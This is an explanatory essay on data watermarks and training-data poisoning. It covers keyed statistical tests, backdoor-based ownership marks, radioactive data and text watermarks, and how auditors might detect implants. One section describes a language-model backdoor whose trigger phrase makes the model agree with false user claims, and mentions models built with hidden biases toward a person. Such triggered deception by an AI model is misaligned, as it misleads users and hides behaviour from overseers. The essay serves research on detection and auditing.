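# What data watermarks show about finding malicious implants in trained models

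## Data marks, backdoors and the auditor's problem

A data mark, or data watermark, is a small deliberate change to a dataset that leaves a testable trace in models trained on it. Data owners use marks to prove later that someone trained a model on their data, since a finished model rarely comes with a list of what went into it. Attackers also change training data, using much the same methods, to make models misbehave on cue. Here, "implant" means any deliberate change to training data meant to leave a chosen trace or behaviour in the trained model, whether harmful or, like a data mark, harmless.

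### How planted data changes a model

A neural network uses a large collection of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a program compares the network's output on an example with the output the example calls for, then shifts each weight slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this across examples, millions of times or more. If a pattern appears in enough examples, the network learns it, whether or not anyone intended that. Data poisoning exploits this by planting data in the training set, without touching the training program. The dose is the amount of planted data, measured as a share of the training set or as a number of documents.

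Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small language model is trained further on questions like "What is the capital of Peru?", including versions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, to teach it to give the right answer regardless. But some of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and for these the model is trained to agree with whatever the user suggested. The trained model answers Lima to the plain question, but when the phrase comes first and the user suggests Quito, it agrees that the capital is Quito.

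That is a backdoor, an implant that makes a model behave in a chosen way when a trigger is present and normally otherwise. The phrase is the trigger and the false agreement is the payload. A trigger need not be a phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models that react to a style of slang and others that turn negative whenever a particular famous person comes up.

Khilar's working backdoors fire on nearly every triggered prompt and leave accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged at about 88 percent, so ordinary use doesn't reveal them. Anyone who knows the trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", can confirm the backdoor with a few prompts. Anyone else would struggle to guess it, because the phrase is four tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token strings.

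### A test with a coin

Suppose a data owner writes twenty yes-or-no questions about things that do not exist, picks each answer by coin flip, and scatters the questions and answers through a dataset before publishing it. The owner's private list of them is the key, the secret someone needs to know what to test for. Later, the owner asks a suspect model the twenty questions and counts how many of its answers match the list. This is a keyed test, a statistical test run by someone who holds the key.

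A model that never saw the data has an even chance of matching on each question. This is true of any such model, even one that says yes to everything, because the randomness came from the owner's coin. These models usually score near ten. The distribution of their scores is called the null distribution, and here anyone can calculate it by hand. The p-value of a score is the probability that a model without the implant would score at least that high. For a score of sixteen, it is about 0.6 percent.

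The false positive rate is the share of models without the implant that the test wrongly flags. If the owner accuses every model that scores sixteen or more, that rate is the same 0.6 percent. The detection rate is the share of models with the implant that the test flags, and it depends on how strongly the model learned the mark. If training on the data raised the chance of a match from 50 to 80 percent, the sixteen-match threshold catches 63 percent of marked models. Even a faint trace can be detected if the owner can ask enough questions. With forty questions and a threshold of twenty-eight, the test would catch 96 percent of marked models, with false positives still under one percent.

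*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) presents nearly this test for image classifiers. Each secret key is a picture of random noise paired with a randomly chosen class. The owner slightly alters a small share of the real images, by default one in a thousand, so that training on them also pushes a model towards the chosen class for each noise picture. The noise pictures themselves never appear in the dataset. A key counts as matched if its class is among the model's top ten predictions. With a thousand possible classes, a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has a one-in-a-hundred chance of matching each key, and would match at least three keys out of ten about once in 8,800 tries. The owner needs only the model's outputs (black-box access), not its weights (white-box access). The paper's subtitle calls the method "harmless targeted data poisoning".

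Calculated false positive rates seem to be close to measured ones. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports 36,000 trials per dataset for a related device, a watermark that a model's maker puts into the model itself. The trials used unmarked models and models marked with a different key. For handwritten digits, a threshold that should have flagged 0.935 percent of trials flagged 0.925 percent. At a much stricter threshold, where about ten false alarms were expected by chance, there were about five on the digits and fifteen on pictures of clothing.

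### Backdoors as proof of ownership

Some data marks are themselves backdoors. In *Black-box Ownership Verification for Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used published backdoor attacks, essentially unchanged, as ownership tests. One was BadNets, a standard attack that stamps a small pattern on some training images and relabels them as a class the attacker chooses. The researchers did this to 10 percent of the images, then trained a model on the dataset normally, as a thief would.

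To test a suspect model, the owner takes 100 ordinary images from other classes and notes the probability that the model gives to the chosen class, first without the pattern and then with it. A paired t-test, which compares the two probabilities for each image, checks whether the pattern raises the probability by more than a set margin, 0.2 in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a cross-shaped pattern raised the probability by 0.99 in one marked network, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³². The mark lowered that network's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Marks made of words or sentences planted in film reviews gave p-values of 10⁻³⁹ or lower. The test is weaker when the model returns only a label. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, some p-values in that setting were between 0.014 and 0.018. *X-Mark* (2026) applies the same probability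 test to medical images.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also ran two controls. Testing an unmarked network with the right pattern gave a p-value of 1. Testing the marked network with a different pattern also gave a p-value of 1, so that test showed no sign of a backdoor strong enough to give 10⁻¹³² with the right pattern.

Bouaziz and colleagues object that nobody has proved that an honest model satisfies the null hypothesis in this test, and that no theory or data supports the margin. I think they are right. The t-test's randomness comes from the choice of 100 images, so the p-value of 10⁻¹³² shows that *this* network reacts to the pattern, but not whether networks that never saw the marked data might react as well. The evidence on that is sixteen tests of unmarked image classifiers, none of which gave a false positive. This is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a false positive rate of several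 percent. The coin test avoids the problem because its null distribution comes from the owner's own randomness.

If a data watermark works as a backdoor, anyone who learns the trigger can force the model to output the chosen class. Li, Bai and colleagues raised this problem with the earlier scheme in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022). Their alternative gives the stamped training images random labels, so that the pattern scatters a model's predictions instead of steering them to one class. The owner then tests whether the pattern lowers the probability of the correct class. The p-values were about 10⁻³⁶ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁻¹⁰ on an ImageNet subset. A stealthier version, which leaves all labels correct, gave 10⁻¹⁴ and 0.003 respectively. Wrong patterns and unmarked models gave values between 0.96 and 1.

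This scheme reduces accuracy more than the original did. Accuracy on the ImageNet subset fell from 67.3 percent to 62.6 with random labels and 59.6 with correct ones. Calling the scheme "harmless" is also an overstatement, since the random-label pattern still makes the CIFAR-10 model misclassify about 92 percent of images, so an abuser can still cause errors but can no longer choose which ones.

An implant that is useless as an attack can still serve as a data mark. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published backdoor attacks on contrastive learning, which trains image models without labels by teaching them that two crops of one picture belong together. With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, two of the six attacks never beat the 10 percent success rate of random guessing, and a third reached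 only 13 to 39 percent, depending on the training method. The researchers still made the third attack one of their four data marks, because images carrying its trigger cluster together in the model's internal representation, and an owner who can produce such images can measure the clustering.

Some ownership methods plant nothing in the data. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by how much they alter the data. The middle group includes backdoor marks and radioactive data, which shifts images along a hidden direction. Dataset inference alters nothing and compares a model's behaviour on the disputed data with its behaviour on similar data the model did not see. Dai and colleagues argue that a rival could run the same procedure and claim the data, because methods of this kind use no key that belongs only to the owner.

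### Declaring harmless poison

Someone who downloads a marked dataset and notices the tampering has no obvious way to tell a harmless implant from an attack. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore think the poisoner should disclose the poisoning to authorised users. They think detectors of poisoned data cannot replace this disclosure, because detectors differ from attack to attack and provide no proof in a dispute. They propose adding a second, keyed signal to the data to disclose the poisoning.

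In the paper's scenario, a company called Alice publishes dash-cam footage altered so that standard models cannot learn from it. Bob, a research lab, signs a licence and receives a key that lets him verify the signal and then remove the alteration. Chad downloads the same files without a key, and the model he trains on them is useless.

The key is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value in an image. Software multiplies each pixel value by its number and adds up the results. For a clean image the terms mostly cancel, leaving a remainder on the order of √*d*, where *d* is the number of pixel values. The signal shifts *q* of those values by up to ε each, in the direction that raises the total, adding about *q*ε. The signal stands out from the remainder once *q* is on the order of √*d*/ε. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so with the ε that Zhu and colleagues used for backdoors, *q*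 would need to be roughly 880, ignoring constant factors.

Their experiments agree fairly well. With 100 altered values, an image carrying the signal outscored a clean one 55 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. With 1,000, it did so 99.7 percent of the time, and the backdoor still worked on 92 percent of triggered images. A poisoner who adds the signal while making the poison, and reserves separate pixel values for each, needs fewer altered values. But a long signal then leaves less room for the poison, and at 2,000 values the same backdoor's success rate fell to 22 percent.

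The scheme uses the key only to test data, never a trained model, so it doesn't help someone who has a model but no dataset. It also depends on a poisoner who, unlike an attacker, wants to be found out.

### Two positions

The data owner in these experiments planted the implant, holds the key, and asks only whether the model was trained on their data. That test is enough for an ownership dispute, even though a negative result rules out only that implant, as the wrong-pattern control showed.

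An outside auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe to use needs a much broader answer. The auditor did not train the model, does not know what was planted, or whether anything was, and so has to search without the key. Hughes and colleagues describe what they regard as the realistic version. Their auditor has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to worry about, such as a secret loyalty to some individual, but has no training data, which an attacker may have deleted, and no clean version of the model for comparison. Khilar also gives the auditor the original model from which someone made the suspect one, and about five ordinary fine-tunes of it (versions trained further on harmless data) to show what normal changes look like. Neither auditor has the trigger. Published searches differ a good deal in how much else the auditor knows.

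The owner's tests have produced some of the most precise measurements of implants in trained models, including how small a dose leaves a trace, how often a test raises a false alarm and what it takes to remove a mark. These numbers are not all evidence about audits, even though the owner's implant and the attacker's can be the same alteration. Some describe what training does to a model, whoever is looking. Others, including 10⁻¹³², describe what a person with the key can see. Which of the owner's results can an auditor use?

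## Radioactive data: a hidden direction in images

Radioactive data, an early data mark for images, gives owners the test with the clearest mathematics. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, trained ordinary classifiers on them, and found a matching tilt in the classifiers' weights. The name comes from the radioactive tracers that doctors follow through the body. All the labels stay correct. The key is a list of random directions, and the main test checks the weights directly for a tilt toward them, without looking for a response to a trigger.

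### Marking the images

An image classifier works in two stages. The first turns an image *x* into a list of *d* numbers called features, written φ(*x*), which fix a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The second has *d* weights for each class. It computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the results, then picks the class with the highest score. A class's weights also define a direction in the feature space, and training turns that direction towards what the images of the class have in common.

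The owner uses this by giving the images one more thing in common. For each class, the owner draws a vector *u* of length one, with every direction equally likely. If the owner could shift the features of the class's images a little along *u*, the shift would help to predict the class, so training would turn the class's weights slightly towards *u* as well.

But owners publish pixels, not features. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore use a network they have already trained, the marking network, whose features are φ₀(*x*). For each image they search for an altered version *x̃* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

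L(*x̃*) = −(φ₀(*x̃*) − φ₀(*x*)) · *u* + λ₁‖*x̃* − *x*‖ + λ₂‖φ₀(*x̃*) − φ₀(*x*)‖

The first term falls as the features move along *u*. The second grows with the change to the pixels, and the third grows with any movement of the features, so together they keep the mark small. The search works much like training, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. It also averages over random crops of the image, because people training models usually crop their images at random for variety.

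In the published version, Sablayrolles and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.0005 and λ₂ to 0.01, and limited the change in any pixel value to 10 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The marked images had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 levels.

A conventional image watermark does much worse because learning it doesn't help a network classify images. When the researchers put a separate watermark in each image, they had to mark the entire dataset to detect the watermarking in the trained classifier, with a p-value of about 10⁻³. A radioactive mark survives training because each class has its own direction.

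### Testing the weights

The owner later obtains the weights of a suspect model. If someone trained that model from scratch, its features will not line up with those of the marking network. Even two networks of the same design can encode the same information in features that differ in order and scale.

So the owner first aligns the two feature spaces by running unmarked images through both networks and using least squares to find a matrix *M* for which φₜ(*x*) ≈ *M*φ₀(*x*), where φₜ(*x*) is the suspect model's features. If each row of *W* holds the suspect model's weights for one class, then *W*φₜ(*x*) ≈ *WM*φ₀(*x*). Each row of *WM* therefore expresses one class's weights in the marking network's coordinates, and the owner can compare it with that class's secret direction.

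The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two, *c*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a model that never saw the marked data, the secret direction is just a random direction with no connection to the weights. In that case *c*² follows a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (*d* − 1)/2, whatever the weights are. For τ between 0 and 1, the p-value is

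P(*c* ≥ τ) = ½ [1 − I(τ²; ½, (*d* − 1)/2)]

where I(*y*; *a*, *b*) is the probability that a Beta variable with parameters *a* and *b* is no larger than *y*. The ½ is there because squaring the cosine hides its sign, and the owner only counts weights that lean towards the direction, not away from it.

The preprint of the paper incorrectly gives P(*c* ≥ τ) as I(τ²; ½, (*d* − 1)/2), which is the probability that the cosine lies between −τ and τ. That formula gives 0 at τ = 0 and 1 at τ = 1, but the correct values are ½ and 0. The error seems confined to the write-up, since the printed formula would have given values near 1 for strongly marked models, and the reported values are tiny. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), a later paper with three of the same researchers, gives the correct two-sided version, without the factor of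 ½.

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, or about 0.044 for *d* = 512. If a class's weights lean towards the secret direction by one standard deviation, the p-value is about 0.16, which is too high to be convincing.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, however, and each has its own secret direction. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, combines the p-values into

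*Z* = −2 (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*₁₀₀₀)

For an unmarked model, each class adds 2 to *Z* on average, so with 1,000 classes *Z* should be about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 63. If every class leans by one standard deviation, each adds about 3.68, so *Z* is about 3,680. This is more than 26 standard deviations above the expected value, and the combined p-value is roughly 10⁻¹⁰². With ten classes and the same lean, *Z* is 36.8, compared with an expected value of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.3, and the p-value is 0.012.

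Fisher's method requires the tests to be independent. For an unmarked model they are, because the owner drew the directions independently, even though the model's weights for "wolf" and "husky" are not independent of each other.

### Results by dose

Sablayrolles and colleagues marked between 1 and 20 percent of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, to make the marks, then trained ResNet-18 and three other designs on the partly marked dataset. In a separate experiment they marked Places205, which has 2.4 million photographs of scenes in 205 classes. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the combined p-value, so −4.85 means a p-value of about 0.000014. All the ImageNet models in the table were trained on randomly cropped images.

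| Model tested | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, marking network's features kept | −38.0 | −138.2 | < −150 | < −150 | |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | −4.85 | −12.63 | −48.8 | < −150 | |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 | < −150 |
| DenseNet-121, from scratch | −5.39 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 | < −150 |
| VGG-16, from scratch | −2.14 | −4.49 | −13.0 | −33.3 | −106.6 |
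| ResNet-18 copy, made by distillation | −1.58 | −3.07 | −13.6 | −34.2 | −137.4 |
| ResNet-18 on Places205, from scratch | | | | −3.30 | −8.14 |

With access to the weights, marking 1 percent of the ImageNet training images, about 13 per class, is enough to detect the mark. The mark also carries over to network designs that the owner did not use, although it is weaker in VGG-16. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the mark more sharply because they overfit more. The evidence for this is weak, because the mark is stronger in ResNet-50 than in ResNet-18 when 1 percent of the images are marked, but equally strong in both at 2 percent.

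The first row is far stronger than the second because its test is much easier: the trainer keeps the marking network's features and retrains only the final layer, so the secret directions apply unchanged to the suspect model. A network trained from scratch, as in the second row, computes different features. The owner tuned the pixel changes to move φ₀, and the same changes may move the new features less, or less consistently. The owner also has to translate the weights through *M*, which is only a linear approximation.

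The gap between 10⁻³⁸ and 10⁻⁴·⁸⁵ still exaggerates the difference in the weights. If all 1,000 classes have the same expected lean and *d* is 512, a p-value of 10⁻³⁸ corresponds to an average lean of about 0.45 standard deviations per class, and 10⁻⁴·⁸⁵ to about 0.15. Pooling the classes turns this threefold difference in lean into a difference of 33 orders of magnitude in the p-value. For the same reason, a model can produce a p-value of 10⁻⁵ even if no single class looks unusual.

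Cropping also affected detection. When ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on central crops only, the test did not detect the mark with 1 percent of the training images marked. The p-value was 0.22 in the preprint and 0.09 in the published version. The researchers think random crops help because the network sees many apparently different images whose features are all shifted in the same direction. When they kept the marking network's features, central crops gave stronger results than random crops, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ at every marked percentage. They attribute this to overfitting.

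Marking the data reduced accuracy slightly. Networks trained from scratch with random crops lost between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points, while ordinary training runs varied by 0.1. To see why the loss was small, the researchers retrained only a final layer and split each class's weights into a part along the original, unmarked direction, a part along the secret direction, and noise. Even with half the data marked, the weights had a cosine of 0.6 with the original direction. The network still mostly uses the ordinary features of the class, and it uses the mark more in classes that are harder to recognize.

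Results on Places205 were much weaker, even though marking 10 percent of the data there means marking more than a thousand images per class. The researchers deliberately used a marking network trained on ImageNet, so it had never learned to tell scenes apart. The test also pools only 205 classes instead of 1,000, which would weaken it, but probably not by this much. An owner who marks data with a poorly matched network would probably need to mark a larger share of it.

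### Without the weights

An owner who can only query the model can use a cruder test, comparing its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on marked images and on the same images without the mark. A model that does better on the marked versions has probably trained on them. On ImageNet, this test required a dose of about 20 percent. At lower doses, the models did better on the unmarked images, as a model trained without the mark would. Sablayrolles and colleagues say the test lacks a rigorous statistical basis, because the geometry doesn't give the distribution of the loss difference in an unmarked model.

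The owner can get a better test by making a copy through distillation, which means training a second network to imitate the full list of probabilities that the first one returns. The owner has the copy's weights and can run the cosine test on them. In the experiment, marking 2 percent of the training images gave the copy a p-value below 10⁻³, while marking 1 percent gave 0.026. This restores the mathematical guarantee without access to the original weights, but the original model must return its probabilities and allow a great many queries. Bouaziz and colleagues criticize the method for needing so many queries, and their own noise-picture keys need no copy.

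Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require marking the images. It uses a model's behaviour to predict whether an image was in the training set, and it correctly identified about 70 percent of training images but misclassified about 38 percent of other images as training images. At the 1 percent dose it gave a p-value of about 0.03, compared with 0.000014 for the mark. To calibrate it, the researchers needed 50,000 similar images that they knew were not in the training set. The cosine test needs held-out images for the alignment but not to work out its null distribution.

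### Controls

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the cosine test on only two unmarked models, a publicly available ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The p-values were 15 and 51 percent. Neither is significant, as expected for unmarked models, but two models are far too few to estimate how often the test raises a false alarm.

As in the coin test, the guarantee comes from the owner's random choice, here of directions, so it doesn't require a typical model or a collection of clean ones for comparison. But the owner must fix the directions before seeing the model. Otherwise, the owner could draw many sets of directions and keep the best one, which could make any model appear to have been trained on the marked data.

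Fernandez and colleagues test the formula more rigorously, but on images rather than trained models. They mark individual images using a secret direction, and classify an image as marked if its features fall close enough to the line through that direction. With the threshold set for one false alarm in a million, they checked the 1,281,167 images in ImageNet, none of which carried the mark, and got one false alarm. They got none in another 100,000 photographs.

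Testing a marked model with the wrong key gives an ordinary p-value, as testing an unmarked model does, because a fresh random direction has no connection to the model's weights. The test is therefore no use to an auditor who lacks the directions, unless some other method can find them.

Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried a backdoor-style mark for comparison. They blended one fixed pattern of Gaussian noise, which looks like television static, into the images of one class without changing the labels. The pattern had an effect only when it was strong enough to see, with a signal-to-noise ratio under 30 decibels. The trained model was then more confident on images with the pattern in about 90 percent of cases, but *any* Gaussian noise had the same effect. The model had learned something like "static means this class", so the test could not distinguish the owner's pattern from somebody else's.

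Backdoor marks do not necessarily fail in this way, as Li, Zhu and colleagues showed with their wrong-pattern control. But the design of a backdoor test does not rule this failure out, so an owner has to check for it.

### Smaller datasets

Tekgul and Asokan repeated the experiment on much smaller image collections in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (2022). They used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, with 500 in each of 100 classes, as well as subsets of CIFAR-100 with 10, 30 and 50 classes. For each dataset, they marked 10 or 20 percent of the images, trained a ResNet-18, and counted a p-value below 5 percent as a detection.

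| Classes × images per class | p-value, 10% marked | p-value, 20% marked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5,000 | 0.0016 | 0.015 |
| 10 × 500 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 30 × 500 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 50 × 500 | 0.024 | 0.0000017 |
| 100 × 500 | 0.000013 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These are far from the values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that most ImageNet models gave at the same doses. Tekgul and Asokan conclude that the cosine test is less effective with at most 30 classes *or* at most 500 images per class. Their results suggest a narrower limit, since the test failed only where both numbers were low. Ten classes were enough with 5,000 images each, and 500 images per class were enough with 50 classes. This fits the mathematics, because a small dataset produces a weaker lean in each class, and fewer classes leave fewer p-values for Fisher's method to combine.

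On CIFAR-10, the p-value got worse when the amount of marked data doubled. The dataset has only ten classes to average over, so differences between training runs could easily cause this, and single values in the table are weak evidence.

The loss test, which had needed 20 percent of the training images to be marked on ImageNet, worked in all ten of these cases. Every marked model did better on the marked images, and all eight unmarked models did worse. Tekgul and Asokan found it odd that a test with less access to the model did better, so they tried to improve the cosine test by aligning the feature spaces with the marked images instead of ordinary ones. The p-values fell to 10⁻⁷² and 10⁻¹⁰² on CIFAR-100, and the test still failed only on the dataset of 10 classes with 500 images each.

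Those figures are less well supported than the earlier ones. The original guarantee holds because, for an unmarked model, the secret directions have no connection to anything else in the calculation, including the matrix *M*. An alignment fitted on the marked images, which contain those directions, could associate each direction with its class and so produce a lean that is not in the suspect model. This may not happen much in practice. Three unmarked networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave p-values of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.54 with the new alignment. But three networks on one dataset are weak support for a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰², and the geometric argument no longer guarantees that such a value is valid.

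Using the original alignment, Tekgul and Asokan tested eight more unmarked models as controls, and the lowest p-value was 0.12. Together with the first two, that makes ten unmarked models with no false alarms at the 5 percent level.

Other attempts at replication add little. EleutherAI, an open research group, reimplemented the method for CIFAR-10 as *radioactive lab* and warns that the original code will not run as released. Its *Releases* page describes the first version as a minimal working example that the group had not fully validated. In the paper on untargeted backdoor marks, Li and colleagues remark that radioactive data seems far less effective on small, low-resolution datasets such as CIFAR-10, and cite a discussion thread about the original code. *SoK* (2024), a survey of methods for auditing datasets, lists the large number of marked images as an open problem, along with possible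 harm to accuracy. The low figure of thirteen images per class comes from ImageNet and may not hold for a dataset with ten classes.

### Trainers who resist

A trainer could try to remove the mark by copying the model, as the owner does in distillation, and using only the copy. Tekgul and Asokan tested this with a published technique for stealing models. They fed 100,000 unrelated ImageNet photographs to each marked model and trained a new network on its answers. With ordinary images for the alignment, the cosine test still detected the mark in both CIFAR-100 copies (p = 0.002 and 0.00004) and in both copies of the full CIFAR-10 model. It missed one of the two 50-class copies (p = 0.07). The loss test failed on two of the ten copies, both of which had lost at least 4.7 percentage points of accuracy.

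The loss test has a simpler weakness, which is that the owner must send the model marked images that the trainer already has in the training set. Tekgul and Asokan point out that a trainer could check each query against the dataset and return a random answer when it matches. They left to future work whether this would succeed if the owner first added some noise to the images. On CIFAR-10, the owner would at least need to send few images. With 10 percent of the data marked, 50 marked images and their 50 unmarked originals were enough, and with 20 percent marked, fewer than 10 of each were enough.

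Sablayrolles and colleagues assume a trainer who treats marked and unmarked data alike, and say that their marks withstand only "blind attacks", such as a change of network design or training procedure. They expect the mark to fail against someone who is looking for it, because "a subspace analysis would likely reveal the marking direction". They did not run such an analysis, but the expectation is reasonable, because the marked images of a class all have features shifted the same way, and standard statistical methods can pick out that kind of shared shift. Someone running this analysis would also have the training data, which contains both marked and unmarked images, while an auditor with only the finished model has just its weights, which align only slightly with the marking direction.

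## Marks in text: random strings, biased word choice and secret responses

Radioactive data relies on changing pixel values by amounts too small to see. Text can't be changed this way, because each token either stays the same or becomes a different one. Owners of text have instead planted strings of random characters, biases in word choice, or training examples that teach a model a secret answer to a secret prompt. All of these affect a language model's next-token probabilities, but only some of the tests for them require access to those probabilities. Others require only the text that the model writes.

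### A random string and its alternatives

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) add the same randomly chosen string of characters to the end of every document in a collection. The owner keeps a record of the string and publishes the documents. On a web page, the string can go in the code, where readers won't see it. Training on the collection repeats the string once per document, so the model begins to memorise it.

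The owner then measures the model's loss on the string. A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100 possible characters would have a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, per character. The loss would be near 0 if the model had memorized the string.

A low loss on the planted string doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on the documents, because some strings are easier to predict than others. So the owner draws many more strings in the same way and measures the loss on those too. For a model that wasn't trained on the documents, the planted string should rank no differently from the others. The p-value is the share of alternative strings with a lower loss than the planted one. As in the coin test, it is valid because the owner chose at random.

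With 1,000 alternatives, this method cannot give a p-value much below 0.001, however well the model has memorized the string. Wei and colleagues therefore also report a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the loss on the planted string and the average loss on the alternatives. They use −2 as the threshold for a false positive rate under 5 percent.

Experiments with small models trained on 100 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, tested what makes a mark strong. Planting the string in more documents lowers the model's loss on it, but going beyond about 200 documents brought little further gain, since the loss cannot fall below zero. A longer string also helps, because the score is an average over the string's characters. Averages over more characters vary less, so the scores of the alternative strings cluster more tightly. If the losses on individual characters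 were independent, a string four times as long would halve the spread and double the Z-score.

A random string is easy to spot, so Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with Unicode lookalikes, different characters that appear identical on screen. They used a list of 28 substitutions. In the stronger version, they chose at random, separately for each word, which letters to replace. The replacements break familiar words into rare tokens that the model learns. With 256 documents, this version was about as detectable as a random string of 20 characters.

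Lookalikes work badly if many owners use them. A word has only a few possible lookalike spellings, so a model trained on several marked collections soon sees most of them, and the alternative spellings are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) put fifty lookalike marks into one dataset and got typical Z-scores between −0.1 and −0.6, far from significant. Random strings barely interfere with each other because there are so many possible strings.

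Commercial models are much larger than those in these experiments and are trained on far more text. When Wei and colleagues enlarged the training set but not the marked collection, the string's mark faded in a model with 70 million parameters (weights) but hardly weakened in one with 410 million. When they enlarged the model and the data together, up to sixfold, the mark stayed strong.

Wei and colleagues could not train a very large model, so they looked for accidental marks in BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens of mostly public data. Posts on the StackExchange forums contain hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from files or other data that look almost random. Some hashes appear often, such as the hash of an empty string, which shows up in error messages. They counted how often each hash occurred in the training data and compared the model's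 loss on it with the loss on random codes of the same length.

Hashes that occurred at least 90 times reliably passed the −2 threshold. Length also mattered. A 128-digit hash with only 12 occurrences scored below −10, while 32-digit hashes were strong only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes with many occurrences scored weakly because all the repeats were in a single document. The figure of 90 is therefore rough, and it comes from a scatter plot of strings that nobody had planted. An owner who spreads a long string over separate documents might need fewer copies.

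The test requires the probability the model gives to each token of a text the owner supplies. This takes less access than having the weights, but more than most chatbots offer.

### Word choice that carries over

Companies that run language models can mark the text their models write so that they can recognise it later. In a widely used scheme, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a new "green list" from the vocabulary at each step, then raises the scores of the tokens on that list before the model chooses the next token. The text reads normally but contains more green tokens than unmarked text would, and anyone with the key can count them.

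In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when another model is trained on watermarked text. In their watermark, the previous two tokens determined which quarter of the vocabulary was on the green list, and a boost multiplied the odds of a green token against any non-green token by about 20. The new model learns that certain tokens tend to follow certain pairs, not the rule behind the lists, so the bias appears only after pairs that were in the watermarked text.

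To test a suspect model, the owner counts how many of its chosen tokens are green. An unmarked model has a one-in-four chance of choosing green each time, so the count follows a binomial distribution. If the owner scores 225,000 tokens, as Sander and colleagues did in some tests, an unmarked model should choose about 56,250 green ones, with a standard deviation of 205. A model whose green share had risen from 25 to 25.5 percent in training would choose 1,125 more, which is 5.5 standard deviations above the expected value and gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the same bias would add only five green tokens, against a standard deviation of 14, which is too small a difference to count as evidence.

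If the owner can see the model's predictions at every position of a text, the best method is to run marked text through the model and score its top-ranked token at each position. This puts the model back in the contexts where it would have learned the bias. An owner who sees only finished answers has to prompt the model and score what it writes, ignoring tokens that follow pairs of tokens rarely found in marked text.

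In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100,000 marked or unmarked instructions with answers, and Sander and colleagues fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on mixtures of marked and unmarked data. The results depend on whether the owner can see the fine-tuned model's predictions and whether the owner kept a copy of the texts that the trainer used.

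| Trainer's texts | What the owner sees | Share of training text marked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Predictions | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Known | Answers only | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unknown | Predictions | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Unknown | Predictions | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unknown | Answers only | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

An owner who doesn't have the trainer's texts has to guess what they were like. When the marked text was in English, testing the model in English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰. Testing in four other languages gave weaker results, with p-values from 10⁻⁷·⁸ to 10⁻²¹·¹, because texts in different languages share few token pairs. The test also weakens when the green list depends on more previous tokens. With all the training text marked and 30,000 tokens scored, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one previous token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. A particular run of four tokens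 seldom occurs twice, so the model has little chance to learn what follows it.

How the trainer fine-tunes the model also affects the strength of the evidence. In another set of runs with only marked text, a tenfold higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, lowered the p-value from 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights raised the p-value to 10⁻¹¹, which is weaker evidence.

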